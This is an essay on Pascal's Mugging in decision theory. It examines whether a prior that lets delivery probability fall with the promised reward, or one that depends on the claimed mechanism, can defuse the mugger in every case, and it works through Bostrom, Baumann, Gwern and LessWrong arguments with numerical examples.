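# Can a prior over claimed mechanisms defuse Pascal's Mugging in every case?

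## The mugger's offer and what a general defence must do

Pascal's Mugging is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure what its choices will lead to. A stranger asks someone for a small payment and promises an enormous reward in return. The person is almost certain that the stranger is lying. But the standard theory of rational choice weights a reward by its probability, and the stranger can always name a reward large enough to make up for the disbelief. The theory then recommends paying, which looks absurd. The problem is to find the faulty step, if there is one.

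The name alludes to Pascal's Wager, the seventeenth-century argument that one should bet on God because eternal life with him would be infinitely good. A critic can reject the Wager by refusing to allow infinite values in the calculation. That reply doesn't work against the mugging, because every reward in it is finite, though there is no largest one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) treats a single outcome of infinite value and a range of finite values with no upper limit as separate difficulties.

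The victim's loss need not stay small either. The essayist Gwern, in *Notes on Pascal's Mugging*, points out that a mugger who can get a wallet this way can keep coming back until the victim is broke, or can ask him to join a cult or help bomb a building.

### Expected utility and evidence

In expected utility theory, a utility measures how good an outcome is, or how strongly the agent prefers it. A probability measures how confident the agent is that the outcome will follow from a given act. To find the act's expected utility, the agent multiplies each outcome's utility by its probability and adds up the results. The agent should choose the act with the highest total.

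The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates the standard theory with a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella. She gives rain a probability of 0.6. Carrying the umbrella is worth 5 to her whatever the weather, since she stays dry but encumbered. Leaving it at home is worth 0 if it rains and 10 if it does not, so its expected utility is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. She should take the umbrella because 5 is greater than 4.

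Her 0.6 is a prior, the probability she assigns before seeing new evidence. She should update it on the evidence using Bayes' theorem. The arithmetic is easiest in odds, which are the probability that a hypothesis is true divided by the probability that it is false. Her odds of rain start at 0.6 to 0.4, or 3 to 2. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) derives the rule that the new odds equal the old odds times the likelihood ratio.

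Suppose the walker now looks out at a cloudless sky, which is four times as probable on a dry day as on a wet one. The likelihood ratio for rain is then 1/4, so her odds of rain drop from 3:2 to 3:8, a probability of about 0.27. Leaving the umbrella behind is now worth about 7.3, so she leaves it at home.

This procedure treats very small probabilities and very large utilities like any others. If a prize becomes a thousand times less likely and a thousand times better, the product of its probability and utility stays the same, which is enough for the mugging to work.

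### Bostrom's dialogue

Philosophers usually discuss the version in *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009), a three-page dialogue. A mugger has forgotten his gun, so he offers Pascal a deal. If Pascal hands over his wallet, the mugger will bring back double its value tomorrow. Pascal declines, and declines again at ten times the value. Asked how likely the mugger is to keep his word, he says perhaps 1 in 1,000. The mugger then offers 2,000 times the contents of the wallet. The wallet holds 10 livres, so he is promising 20,000 livres, which at 1 in 1,000 has an expected value of 20 livres.

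Pascal has a good answer. He might assign a probability of 1 in 1,000 to receiving 100 livres, but he assigns a far lower one to receiving 20,000, because "I doubt you even have that much money".

The mugger stops talking about money and turns to utility. Pascal confirms that he maximises expected utility and measures utility in happy days of life. Two thousand happy days are twice as good to him as one thousand, and his utility has no upper bound. Pascal also rejects risk aversion and any discount for later rewards, although the mugger says he does not strictly need those two concessions. The mugger then claims to be an Operator of the Seventh Dimension whose magical powers let him supply any finite amount of utility he promises.

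Pascal puts the probability of the magic powers at one in a quadrillion (10⁻¹⁵). The mugger then asks for the probability that he has the powers and will use them to keep any promise he might make that night, "however extravagantly generous it may seem". Pascal reasons that a real Operator might well be truthful about this too, and answers one in 10 quadrillion (10⁻¹⁶).

The rest is multiplication. The 10 livres are worth one happy day to Pascal, and one happy day is one util, the unit of value. A promise of 10 quadrillion happy days would have an expected value of exactly 1 util, the same as the price, and Pascal would have no reason to prefer either course. The mugger feels generous and offers 1,000 quadrillion:

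10¹⁸ utils × 10⁻¹⁶ = 100 utils, for a payment of 1.

Pascal can find no flaw in the mathematics. He wonders whether he is confused about infinity, but the mugger assures him that the powers he claims are strictly finite, and Pascal hands over the wallet.

### Yudkowsky's threat

Bostrom took the name from an earlier and rougher version in Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Mugging* (2007). In that version, a stranger demands five dollars and says that otherwise he will use magic powers from outside the Matrix, the simulated world of the film, to run a program that simulates and kills 3↑↑↑↑3 people.

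The arrows are the computer scientist Donald Knuth's notation, in which each extra arrow repeats the operation that has one fewer arrow. One arrow is ordinary exponentiation, so 3↑3 is 3 × 3 × 3 = 27. Two arrows repeat the exponentiation, so 3↑↑3 is 3 to the power of 3³, or 3²⁷, which is 7,625,597,484,987. Three arrows repeat the two-arrow operation, so 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents (three to the power of three to the power of three and so on) with 7,625,597,484,987 threes in it. A tower of only four threes already has about 3.6 trillion digits. Four arrows give 3↑↑↑(3↑↑↑3), where the number of repetitions is 3↑↑↑3.

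Yudkowsky grants that the stranger's story is extremely improbable. He suggests a probability written as a decimal point, then as many zeros as the Bible has letters, then a 1. Multiplying 3↑↑↑↑3 by that fraction still gives, for all practical purposes, 3↑↑↑↑3. He was partly concerned about machines, because a person would laugh the stranger off, but a program built to multiply probabilities by utilities would act on the result.

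Yudkowsky's stranger threatens other people, while Bostrom's offers a reward to Pascal himself. *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem*, an October 2010 post on the discussion forum LessWrong, emphasizes this difference. It argues that a threat is easy to deal with, since an agent can commit beforehand to ignore all blackmail and accept only trades that benefit both sides. But the commitment deters only a mugger who knows about it and cares, and an agent that multiplies 3↑↑↑↑3 lives by the probability that this mugger does not care still faces the original problem. The post is right, though, that the commitment does not help against Bostrom's mugger, who proposes the kind of trade the agent has promised to accept. The threat also concerns a vast number of people and the reward only one, which matters for replies that count how many people an agent could affect.

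The numbers also differ in kind. Any particular record of sixty coin tosses has a probability lower than 1 in Bostrom's 10¹⁸, so it isn't outlandish to hold a belief that weakly. No record of coin tosses that anyone could write down has a probability anywhere near as low as 1 in 3↑↑↑↑3. Yet 3↑↑↑↑3 takes only six characters to write, so a prior that penalises hypotheses only for the length of their description will hardly penalise a hypothesis that includes it. Bostrom's mugger could have used such a number too, since he claims he can grant any finite amount, but he stopped at 10¹⁸ because it was enough.

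The 2010 post was a response to the philosopher Peter Baumann. In *Counting on numbers* (2009), Baumann had replied to Bostrom that Pascal's belief in the mugger's promise should weaken as the sum rises. The post's objection was that this belief depends on the means of delivery, which in the dialogue is the same magic whatever the sum.

### A test for safety

The mechanism in the mugger's offer is the means by which he would produce the payoff, such as a bank account, magic or control of a simulation. Some mechanisms have a cap, the largest payoff they could deliver. When Pascal doubts that the mugger has 20,000 livres, he is relying on the cap on a street robber's savings. The magic of the Seventh Dimension has no cap. *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (Hiller and Hasan, 2023) continues the dialogue, and in it the mugger says he can deliver any finite amount, "without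 limit", but not an infinite one.

The reliability of a mechanism is the probability that the payoff arrives if the mechanism is real. Pascal gives a probability of 10⁻¹⁵ to the magic being real and 10⁻¹⁶ to the magic being real and the promise being kept, so his answers imply a reliability of one in ten for a genuine Operator.

What the decision depends on is the delivery probability, the probability that the promised n utils arrive, given that the mugger has made the offer and Pascal has accepted it. For a single mechanism this is the probability that the mechanism is real, given the offer, times its reliability. Above the cap it is zero. If several rival mechanisms might lie behind the same promise, their contributions add up. Write q(n) for the delivery probability of an offer of n utils, and c for the price in utils. An agent with unbounded utility is safe from a family of offers only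 if

n × q(n) < c for every n.

A defence must pass the test for every n, because the mugger chooses n and needs only one that works. Pascal's q(n) is 10⁻¹⁶ whatever the mugger promises, so if giving in loses him 1 util, he fails the test at every n above 10¹⁶.

A delivery probability that falls as the promise grows may still not fall fast enough. Take an agent for whom q(n) is 1/(1,000√n), so that a promise a hundred times larger is ten times less credible. The expected payoff is √n/1,000, so the agent pays the mugger's price of 1 util for any promise above a million utils. If q(n) is instead 1/(2n), every offer has an expected payoff of half a util and the agent always refuses. Gwern notes that if probability shrinks more slowly than the reward grows, the mugger only has to raise his offer, whereas if it shrinks as fast or faster, an agent that turned down a small offer will also turn down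 a large one. But the agent may accept the small offer. If q(n) is 5/n for all promises above 5 utils, the probability shrinks exactly as fast as the promise grows, and the agent still pays 1 util every time for an expected 5.

For the same reason, an upper limit on the expected payoff is not enough unless it is below the mugger's price. A commenter on *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* proposed an "Anti-Mugging Axiom" under which, for any state of knowledge, probability times utility must stay below some bound. Another commenter replied that if the bound were worth twenty happy years, muggers could keep robbing the agent until it could barely afford to eat.

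The test includes only the promised payoff and the price, not any other consequences of paying or refusing. Some replies to the mugger depend on those other consequences, such as the chance that an unseen rival rewards people who keep their wallets.

### What a general defence requires

Readers of the 2010 post suggested capping utility or ignoring probabilities below some threshold. Its author agreed that either would work but wanted "a fully general solution". For a defence that relies on belief alone, this means one prior, fixed before the agent hears any offer, that leads the agent to turn down every unsupported offer, whatever its size or mechanism. An offer is unsupported if nothing supports it except the mugger's word and props that anyone could supply, such as the pale face and black clothes that Bostrom's mugger points to as telltale signs of an Operator.

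To work in every case, a prior over claimed mechanisms must cover every offer that anyone could describe. If it covers bank accounts and magic but not simulations, the mugger can claim to be running a simulation. He may also know the prior as well as the agent does, and can then search for one combination of number and story for which the promised payoff times its probability exceeds the price.

The agent must also settle the prior in advance, as a complete rule that assigns a probability to each possible offer. Otherwise it can wait for the offer and then choose a probability that makes it unattractive. Hiller and Hasan's Pascal does something close to this when the mugger improves his terms, and the mugger complains, with some justification, that the new probabilities are ad hoc. The agent need not commit to a single probability before hearing the sum, as Baumann thought Pascal had mistakenly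 done. The size of the promise is information, and even Hiller and Hasan's mugger lets Pascal lower his estimate after hearing it.

A defence must also let evidence change the answer. Otherwise the problem would be trivial, since an agent could assign probability zero to every payoff above some size and never pay for a chance at one. One commenter on the 2010 post came close to recommending this, proposing a probability of zero for anyone's ability to produce arbitrary amounts of utility. But zero odds multiplied by any likelihood ratio are still zero, so such an agent would learn nothing even from watching the mugger work miracles. Gwern's example is stars flashing on and off in choreographed patterns, which should make anyone take the idea of a simulated world more seriously. Bostrom's Pascal could learn from such a sight because he starts with a probability of one in 10 quadrillion, not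 zero. He would reach even odds after seeing something 10 quadrillion times more probable if the mugger's claim were true than if it were false.

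## The case for letting the probability fall as the promise grows

An agent can give every promise a non-zero probability and still refuse them all if the probability falls fast enough as the promise grows. Baumann makes this reply to Bostrom in *Counting on numbers*, published in the same issue of *Analysis* as Bostrom's dialogue.

### Going second

Baumann begins with three games. In the first, two players each name a number and the higher number wins. Few people would play if they had to go first. In the second game, the first player names n, the second player names m, and the second player wins if m × 1/n is greater than 1. That happens only when m is greater than n, so this is the first game with a fraction added. In the third, which Baumann calls "Looks Like A Tricky Game", a player can keep a possession or hand it over for a probability p of getting something with utility m.

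Suppose the possession is worth 1 util, and the player says that p is 1/n before the mugger promises a reward of m utils. Handing it over then has an expected payoff of m/n, so an expected-utility maximiser gives it up whenever m is greater than n. Pascal named 10 quadrillion for n, the mugger named 1,000 quadrillion for m, and Pascal lost his wallet. In Hiller and Hasan's version, Pascal notices the trick. He compares the deal to a contest over who can say the higher number, in which "the person who goes second can always win", and he won't give any odds until he has heard the reward.

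Waiting to hear the promise doesn't help Pascal by itself, though. If his probability were 10⁻¹⁶ for every promise, he would still pay after hearing an offer of 10¹⁸ days. Waiting helps only if the number promised changes the probability. But in that case he doesn't need to wait, because he can write down beforehand a function that gives a probability for each n, as Hiller and Hasan's Pascal eventually does, and let the mugger read it.

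So the reply depends on Baumann's claim that the probability of delivery varies with the sum promised. He calls independence "extremely implausible", but *Notes on Pascal’s Mugging* objects that he offers no further justification.

In Bostrom's "Pascal's Mugging", Pascal thinks the mugger is much less likely to produce 20,000 livres than 100. Anyone who can hand over 20,000 livres can also hand over 100, but many people could hand over only the smaller sum. The probability that a stranger can deliver n livres can therefore stay level or fall as n rises, but it can't go up. This doesn't tell us how fast the probability falls or whether it ever stops falling.

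### The card trick

A commenter in the 2010 discussion on LessWrong argued for Baumann's premise with an example. Suppose Pascal gives a probability of 1 in 10³⁰ to the mugger having magical powers and keeping any promise he makes. If the mugger then promises to do an easy card trick, Pascal should put the probability of seeing it at something like 0.8, and 1 in 10³⁰ would be ridiculous.

The commenter explained that a single probability for "he will keep his promise" depends on an assumption about which promises the mugger is likely to make. Suppose Pascal thinks the mugger is equally likely to promise a card trick, which he would perform with probability 0.8, and quadrillions of happy days, which he would deliver with probability 10⁻¹⁶. The overall probability that he keeps his promise is then about 0.4, which is badly wrong for both. Once Pascal hears the promise, he has to use the probability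 for that promise instead of the average.

The original poster answered that Pascal had instead estimated the probability that the mugger has magic and uses it to keep his word. A card trick done by real magic is about as improbable as anything else done by real magic. This is correct, but Pascal's decision depends on whether he will receive what the mugger promised, and the mugger can perform a card trick by sleight of hand. The probability that matters to Pascal therefore does drop from 0.8 to 10⁻¹⁶ as the promise grows.

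The drop is also limited. The probability falls to whatever Pascal assigns to magic, because sleight of hand can't produce quadrillions of happy days. The example gives him no reason to lower it again when the mugger raises the promise from a quadrillion days to a quintillion.

If "any" in the mugger's question means "every", Pascal's answer of 10⁻¹⁶ is the probability that the mugger would keep every promise, not an average across promises. A mugger who would keep every promise would keep the promise of n utils, so Pascal's probability for that promise can't be lower than 10⁻¹⁶, however large n is. He can go lower only if he treats the making of the offer as evidence against the mugger. If Pascal wants his probability to keep falling towards zero as n grows, he should have said that the probability of the mugger keeping every conceivable promise was zero, and considered particular promises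 separately.

### Whether a fixed probability is incoherent

Baumann finds it implausible that an agent has a minimum probability that applies to every offer, and Gwern tries to show that it is impossible. A mugger might promise any of infinitely many amounts. If each has a non-zero probability of delivery, Gwern argues, then the probability that the mugger delivers on any offer is the sum of an infinite series of non-zero terms, and the obvious values for such a sum are 1 and infinity. Both are absurd, so no agent can have such a minimum.

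One reason the argument fails is that an infinite series of positive terms can have any positive sum. For example, 1/2,000 + 1/4,000 + 1/8,000 and so on adds up to 1/1,000.

More importantly, there was no reason to add these probabilities together. Probabilities must sum to at most 1 when the outcomes exclude each other, as the faces of a die do. But "he would pay 10 if he promised 10" and "he would pay 20 if he promised 20" can both be true. A rich and honest aunt might have a 0.99 probability of paying any whole number of pounds she promised, from 1 to 1,000. Those thousand probabilities are consistent even though they add up to 990.

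Assuming the mugger makes exactly one promise, the probabilities of the different promises he might make must add up to 1, but the probabilities that he would keep each one need not. The overall probability that he keeps his word is the average of these second probabilities, weighted by how likely he is to make each promise. If they are all 10⁻¹⁶, the average is 10⁻¹⁶ whatever the weights. Gwern is right that nobody can choose a whole number at random with an equal chance for each, but that limits beliefs about which promise the mugger will make, not about whether he will keep it.

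Gwern's second argument is from computability. The mugger might be running any program, and no algorithm can compute what fraction of all programs would keep their promise once someone accepts their offer. That fraction is the same kind of quantity as Chaitin's constant, the probability that a randomly chosen program halts. Gwern concludes that an agent shouldn't assign a probability in advance and should make it depend on the details of the offer. But the fraction of programs that would keep a promise of exactly 1,000 utils is also uncomputable, so knowing the size of the promise doesn't make the problem easier.

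The axioms of probability therefore allow the probability to stay fixed as the promise grows, so anyone who thinks a fixed probability is mistaken has to argue from what muggers are like.

### Three rates of decline

Gwern distinguishes three cases, according to whether the probability falls more slowly than the promise grows, at the same rate, or faster. Suppose three agents each give a probability of 1 in 20 to a promise of 10 utils. Accepting the offer means giving up 1 util, so all three refuse, because the expected payoff is only half a util. As the promise grows, the slow agent's probability falls with the square root of the promise, the proportional agent's falls in step with the promise, and the fast agent's falls with the square of the promise.

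| Agent | Delivery probability | Promise of 10 | Promise of 1,000 | Promise of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.05 × √(10/n) | 1 in 20, worth 0.5 utils | 1 in 200, worth 5 utils | 1 in 6,325, worth 158 utils |
| Proportional | 0.5/n | 1 in 20, worth 0.5 utils | 1 in 2,000, worth 0.5 utils | 1 in 2 million, worth 0.5 utils |
| Fast | 5/n² | 1 in 20, worth 0.5 utils | 1 in 200,000, worth 0.005 utils | 1 in 200 billion, worth 0.000005 utils |

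A mugger can exploit the slow agent simply by promising more. The agent breaks even at a promise of 40 utils and pays for anything larger. Halving all its probabilities after each broken promise doesn't protect it, because the mugger can come back the next day and promise four times as much.

Gwern's mugger gets around the fast agent by dividing up the offer. Instead of asking for $20, he asks for a penny and mentions that he will ask 1,999 more times. Each reward is now so small that the agent finds it much more credible. In the table's terms, the mugger asks for 1 util and promises 1,000, and the fast agent refuses because it expects only 0.005 utils back. So he makes a hundred separate promises of 10 utils and asks for 0.01 utils each time. The agent gives each promise a probability of 1 in 20, so it expects half a util back, fifty times what it gives up. It accepts all hundred, giving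 up the same 1 util in total but now expecting 50 back. Gwern objects that the mugger has changed the agent's decision just by relabelling the deal.

Gwern concludes that the proportional rate is right because an agent using it values an offer the same however the mugger divides it. This is a mistake, at least for a probability that depends only on the size of the promise. The proportional agent also gives 10 utils a probability of 1 in 20. It values the single promise of 1,000 utils at half a util and the hundred promises of 10 at 50 utils, as the fast agent does. Only an agent whose probability never changes gets the same total both ways, and that is the agent Baumann set out to correct.

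Gwern's claim would be true if the probability depended on the ratio of the promise to the payment, since dividing an offer doesn't change that ratio. But then a promise of a million utils for 1,000 would be just as credible as a promise of 10 utils for 0.01, and the probability would no longer reflect the idea that large sums are harder to deliver.

The real error is to add up the hundred promises as if unconnected strangers had made them, when one man made them all. If he is a liar, he will break every one, and if he has only 10 utils to give, he will keep one and break ninety-nine. After buying the first promise, the agent should evaluate the second by asking how likely the man is to deliver 20 utils in total.

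Assume that this equals the probability for a single promise of 20, and that a mugger who can't pay everything pays what he can. The proportional agent then expects 0.5 utils from the first promise, 0.25 from the second and 0.01 from the fiftieth, which only equals the price. It stops after buying 49 promises for about half a util in total, and the fast agent stops after seven. Neither is being foolish, because someone who thinks there is a 1 in 20 chance of getting ten happy days for a hundredth of a happy day ought to take the deal.

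If the mugger sells all hundred promises as one package for 1 util, the proportional agent expects about 2.6 utils from it and buys, while the fast agent expects about 0.8 and refuses. Adding more promises widens the gap, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on grows without limit, whereas 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 and so on never reaches 1.65. The first sum grows very slowly, so the mugger would need a package of about 270 million promises to get 10 utils out of the proportional agent, but he can name a number that large as easily as any other.

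So Gwern's ranking is backwards. If an agent's probability falls in exact inverse proportion to the size of the promise, the agent is safe against any single promise that the mugger either keeps in full or breaks, as long as it refuses the small ones. To be safe against a mugger who says he will pay as much as he can, up to n, the agent needs a probability that falls somewhat faster.

Gwern also has doubts about the proportional rate because it implies that the agent expects the same payoff from every deal, whatever its size, which he finds "kind of strange". He wonders whether the probability should follow some other curve up to the total wealth of the earth and fall proportionally only after that. Beliefs about actual people probably don't follow any of the three curves. For a street robber, the probability might be nearly constant for promises up to the amount in his pockets and then drop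 steeply. Robin Hanson suggests that few people can be in a position to affect very many others, which would at least give a reason for a rate of one in n.

### The Anti-Mugging Axiom

The Anti-Mugging Axiom from the 2010 discussion states the view without choosing a curve. It bounds P(E|X) × U(E|X), the probability of an event E given the agent's knowledge X, multiplied by the utility of that event. The bound can differ for each X, so an agent that obeys the axiom may still learn tomorrow that far more is at stake than it believes today.

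That freedom is enough for the mugging to work. After Bostrom's Pascal hears a promise of n days, he expects n × 10⁻¹⁶ utils from it. This is finite for any n, so the promise doesn't make him break the axiom. But by choosing n, the mugger also chooses Pascal's state of knowledge and the bound that comes with it.

Another commenter therefore applied the requirement to the pair formed by the agent's utility function and its predictor, the method it uses to get probabilities from evidence. Let X(n) be a body of evidence in which only the number n varies, such as "the mugger promised n utils". The pair is vulnerable if, for some such X, the expected payoff P(E|X(n)) × U(E|X(n)) grows without bound as n grows. The commenter thought this flaw serious enough that a vulnerable pair should count as incompatible. Of the three agents, only the slow one has a vulnerable pair for a single promise. A stricter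 version from the same discussion requires the expected payoff to shrink towards zero as the utility grows, and only the fast agent satisfies it.

The commenter who proposed the axiom saw a danger in strengthening it so that one bound applied to all states of knowledge. The agent could then never believe in sufficiently large amounts of utility, even if they were real. With a bound of 1 util, it could never assign a probability above one in a million to receiving a million utils, even after receiving them.

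The condition on pairs also has this problem. Its proposer was "pretty sure" that it didn't, because a mugger could still get past it with evidence that wasn't part of X(n). But X(n) could itself be strong evidence, such as "I have just watched n utils arrive". These bodies of evidence also differ only in one number. An agent that trusts what it sees will be nearly certain of the payoff for every n, so its expected payoff will grow without limit, which the condition rules out. Taken literally, the condition forbids an agent with unbounded utility from continuing to believe what it sees as n grows.

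It can be repaired by applying it only to unsupported offers and setting the bound below the mugger's price, c. This restores the test that n × q(n) must stay under c. An agent that passes this test can still believe in a million utils when it sees them.

### Whether values should shape beliefs

The commenter who proposed the condition on pairs admitted that he knew of no reason for it other than Pascal's Mugging. This is the main weakness of the whole approach. Beliefs should follow the evidence, but here the agent seems to be adjusting them to keep its utility function from leading it to bad decisions.

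Suppose two people meet the same mugger. One values every extra happy day as much as the last. The other cares less and less about extra days, and wouldn't value any number of them at more than a thousand utils. Under the condition, the second person may give the mugger's promise the same small probability however many days he offers, while the first has to lower it as the number rises, even though both have the same evidence about him. If the first person came to share the second's values, he could raise his probability that the mugger would keep his word without any new evidence.

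Another participant in the 2010 discussion asked for proof that improbability and value are proportional. His example was a program that flips a sign in other computations. A simple program could do this, and the consequences could be enormous. If so, a vast payoff need not be correspondingly improbable.

The best reply is that a prior about what people can deliver is a belief about the world, and it would be odd to have no such belief. The prior can even set how fast the probability falls as the promise grows. Let C be the largest number of happy days that a stranger could and would deliver, which is zero for a liar. If P is the probability that C is at least n, those cases alone contribute at least n × P to the average value of C. So P can't be greater than that average divided by n, a result known as Markov's inequality.

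Suppose Pascal thinks that people who ask for wallets in dark alleys give back, on average, a hundredth of a happy day. He can't then consistently give a promise of 1,000 days a probability above 1 in 100,000, or a promise of a million days a probability above 1 in 100 million. These limits follow from his belief about people in alleys, not from a wish to get rid of the mugger, and someone with quite different values could share that belief. Offering to pay as much as he can, up to n, doesn't help the mugger either, because the expected payoff of that offer can't exceed the average value of C.

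Elections are a more ordinary case of a probability that shrinks as the stakes grow. *What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness*, a later defence of scaling on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that a voter among N people has roughly a 1 in N chance of changing the result. That figure comes from how elections work, regardless of what the voter values, and the post accepts it as part of a good argument for voting. The post objects instead to the argument that because we can't rule out a vast effect, we can't give it a very small probability. Bostrom's mugger makes much the same argument when he reminds Pascal that "we are all fallible".

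Markov's inequality protects Pascal only if the average value of C is below the mugger's price and stays there when the mugger names a larger number. That is reasonable to believe for livres, since there are only so many in the world. But in the dialogue, Pascal has already granted a one in 10 quadrillion chance that this stranger could and would supply any finite number of happy days, and that chance alone makes the average infinite.

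## The objection that belief depends on the mechanism, not the sum

The anonymous paper *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* allows that belief in a promise may shrink as the promise grows, but denies that it always does. Bostrom's mugger would use the same magic to supply one happy day or a quintillion, so Pascal's belief should depend on whether the mugger has that magic.

The same can happen without magic. Suppose a stranger says he has stolen the password to a bank's ledger and can type any balance into anyone's account. Most of the doubt is about whether he has the password. Someone who believed he had it would have little reason to think he could add a thousand pounds but not a million.

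### Adding up the mechanisms

The credence in a mechanism is the probability that it is real and is the one the mugger would use, given his offer. Write a₁ for the credence in the first mechanism and r₁(n) for its reliability when the promise is n utils, and so on for the others. The delivery probability is then

q(n) = a₁ × r₁(n) + a₂ × r₂(n) + a₃ × r₃(n) + …

The possibility that the mugger is simply lying adds nothing to this sum.

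In the dialogue, the mugger could pay a promised sum from savings or by magic, because Bostrom's mugger says his magic can produce any finite amount of money or utility. Pascal gives him a 1 in 1,000 chance of returning 100 livres, presumably from savings. Suppose Pascal would put the chance of his paying 20,000 livres from savings at one in a million, and the chance of his paying more than all the money in France that way at zero. Magic adds 10⁻¹⁶ to the probability of payment, whatever the sum. If every 10 livres buys Pascal one more happy day, his expected payoffs are as follows.

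| Promise in utils | Main mechanism | Delivery probability | Expected payoff in utils |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Savings | 1 in 1,000 | 0.01 |
| 2,000 | Savings | 1 in 1 million | 0.002 |
| 10¹² | Magic | 10⁻¹⁶ | 0.0001 |
| 10¹⁶ | Magic | 10⁻¹⁶ | 1 |
| 10¹⁸ | Magic | 10⁻¹⁶ | 100 |

Baumann is right about the top of the table, where the delivery probability drops by a factor of 10 trillion as the promised sum outgrows the mugger's savings. After that the probability stops dropping and the expected payoff starts to climb, so the 2010 post is right about the bottom.

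The post does skip a step, because a mugger with access to a mechanism may still not deliver. In *Notes on Pascal's Mugging*, Gwern imagines a universe in which a perverse god holds most of the utility and sends out muggers, only one of whom will deliver. If there are a million muggers, an agent could be certain that the god exists and still give any one mugger a reliability of one in a million. So the objection also needs the premise that reliability stays above some positive level, however low, as the promise grows. Gwern's example satisfies this premise for any prize the universe can hold, since the chance of meeting the right mugger doesn't depend on the size of the prize. Pascal grants the premise without that limit when he gives a genuine Operator a one in ten chance of keeping any promise.

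### The floor

Suppose that one uncapped mechanism has a credence of at least a and a reliability of at least r at every n. The other terms in the sum are zero or positive, so they can't pull the total below this mechanism's share, and q(n) is at least a × r. This is a floor. The expected payoff is then at least n × a × r, which is more than the price c whenever

n > c / (a × r).

With Bostrom's figures, the threshold is again 10¹⁶ utils.

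Greater scepticism only raises the reward at which Pascal would accept. In *Pascal's Muggle* (2013), Yudkowsky says he would give a probability below 1 in 10¹⁸ to a random person being a "Matrix Lord", someone who runs our world as a computer simulation. Suppose Pascal gave the Operator a probability of 10⁻¹⁸ and kept the reliability at one in ten. He would turn down an offer of 10¹⁸ happy days, which would be worth a tenth of a util, and accept one of 10²⁰, which would be worth 10 utils.

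Doubt about whether the mechanism exists also differs from doubt about its reliability when the offer is repeated. One commenter on the 2010 post calculated that someone who owned all the money in the world, and kept paying $10 for a one-in-a-quadrillion chance, would still be 94.08% likely to run out before winning. This treats each payment as an independent chance to win. Another commenter imagined a game that is probably impossible to win but that pays out 99.99% of the time if it is possible. A player could keep losing this game forever, and the commenter concluded that nobody should play when the doubt is about whether the prize exists.

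That doesn't follow for an agent who maximises expected utility, because the first play is worth the same whichever kind of doubt makes the probability small. The kind of doubt does change how much the agent learns from losing. In the 99.99% game, a loss is 10,000 times more probable if the game is impossible than if it is possible, so each loss divides the odds that it is possible by 10,000. A mugger in this position has to promise 10,000 times as much the next day to make the offer as attractive as before, which he can do because his mechanism has no cap.

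### What Pascal concedes about "any promise"

Pascal implicitly concedes that the magic's reliability is constant when he gives a probability of 10⁻¹⁶ to the claim, call it A, that the mugger would keep any promise he might make. A entails K(n), the claim that the mugger would keep a promise of n utils, so Pascal is committed to a probability of at least 10⁻¹⁶ for every K(n) before he hears a number. This puts a floor under the probability of delivery unless naming a large sum counts against the mugger, with a weight that grows without limit as the sum rises.

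The agent's trouble therefore begins before anyone makes an offer. One commenter on the 2010 post asked why Pascal should wait for the mugger, when the next person he meets might be planning an enormous blessing for reasons of their own. The commenter wrote that if the mugger can exploit you, you have "already been mugged by your own decision theory".

Pascal could take back his answer and give A a probability of zero. Whether this helps depends on how he thinks the mugger's limits work. Suppose anyone who would deliver a large sum would also deliver every smaller one. Then the probability of K(n) never increases as n rises, and by the standard axioms it approaches the probability of A. If A has a probability of zero, the probability of K(n) has no floor above zero.

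But suppose Pascal thinks a real Operator would toss a fair coin for each promise he might make and keep only those that came up heads. The probability that such an Operator would keep every one of infinitely many possible promises is zero. He would still have a one-half chance of keeping any particular promise, so Pascal's credence that it will be kept is never less than half his credence that the Operator is real. Pascal can therefore lose his wallet even if he is certain that nobody would keep every promise.

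Observation also cannot settle whether a mechanism is uncapped. If the mugger supplied 10¹⁸ happy days, Pascal would learn that the cap, if there is one, is at least that high. But an Operator with no cap and one with a cap of 10³⁰ would both have supplied those days, so receiving them gives Pascal no reason to favour one over the other. However many days he receives, the relative odds of "no cap" and "a cap higher than anything so far" stay where his prior put them. If he gives "no cap" a probability of exactly zero, no experience of this kind could correct him.

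### Capped mechanisms can fail too

The LessWrong post *Pascal’s Mugging, Finite or Unbounded Resources?* distinguishes a mugger whose home world has large but finite resources from one whose home world has unbounded resources. It argues that the mugging fails in both cases, for different reasons, and that much of the mugging's appeal comes from conflating the two cases.

The distinction is useful, but finite resources don't make an offer safe. Pascal could dismiss any promise above the cap if he knew what the cap was, but he doesn't. Gwern discusses an agent in a universe that can provide at most a trillion utils. Someone suggests to the agent that this universe is a simulation inside a much larger one. Gwern thinks the agent should ignore the suggestion, since it has no reason to believe that the outer universe is any particular size. But an agent that doesn't know the size must spread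 its credence over the possible sizes, and some ways of spreading it leave the agent vulnerable to the mugger.

Suppose the possible mechanisms are numbered k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Mechanism k always delivers up to a cap of 4ᵏ utils. Its prior probability is 2⁻ᵏ, so the probabilities (1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on) add up to 1.

A promise of exactly 4ᵏ utils is within reach of mechanism k and all the later ones. The delivery probability is therefore

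2⁻ᵏ + 2⁻⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ + 2⁻⁽ᵏ⁺²⁾ + … = 2 × 2⁻ᵏ.

When n is 4ᵏ, √n is 2ᵏ, so the delivery probability is 2/√n. For promises between one cap and the next, it lies between 1/√n and 2/√n. The probability falls towards zero as n grows, so it has no floor. But the expected payoff of a promise of 4ᵏ is 4ᵏ × 2 × 2⁻ᵏ, or 2√n, which grows without limit. A floor is sufficient to make an agent exploitable, but not necessary.

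If mechanism k instead has a prior probability of 3 × 4⁻ᵏ, the probabilities are 3/4, 3/16, 3/64 and so on, which again add up to 1. The delivery probability for a promise of n = 4ᵏ utils is then 4 × 4⁻ᵏ, or 4/n, so the expected payoff is 4 utils however large k is. Promises between the caps have a lower expected payoff.

| Promise in utils | Delivery probability, prior 2⁻ᵏ | Expected payoff | Delivery probability, prior 3 × 4⁻ᵏ | Expected payoff |
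|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
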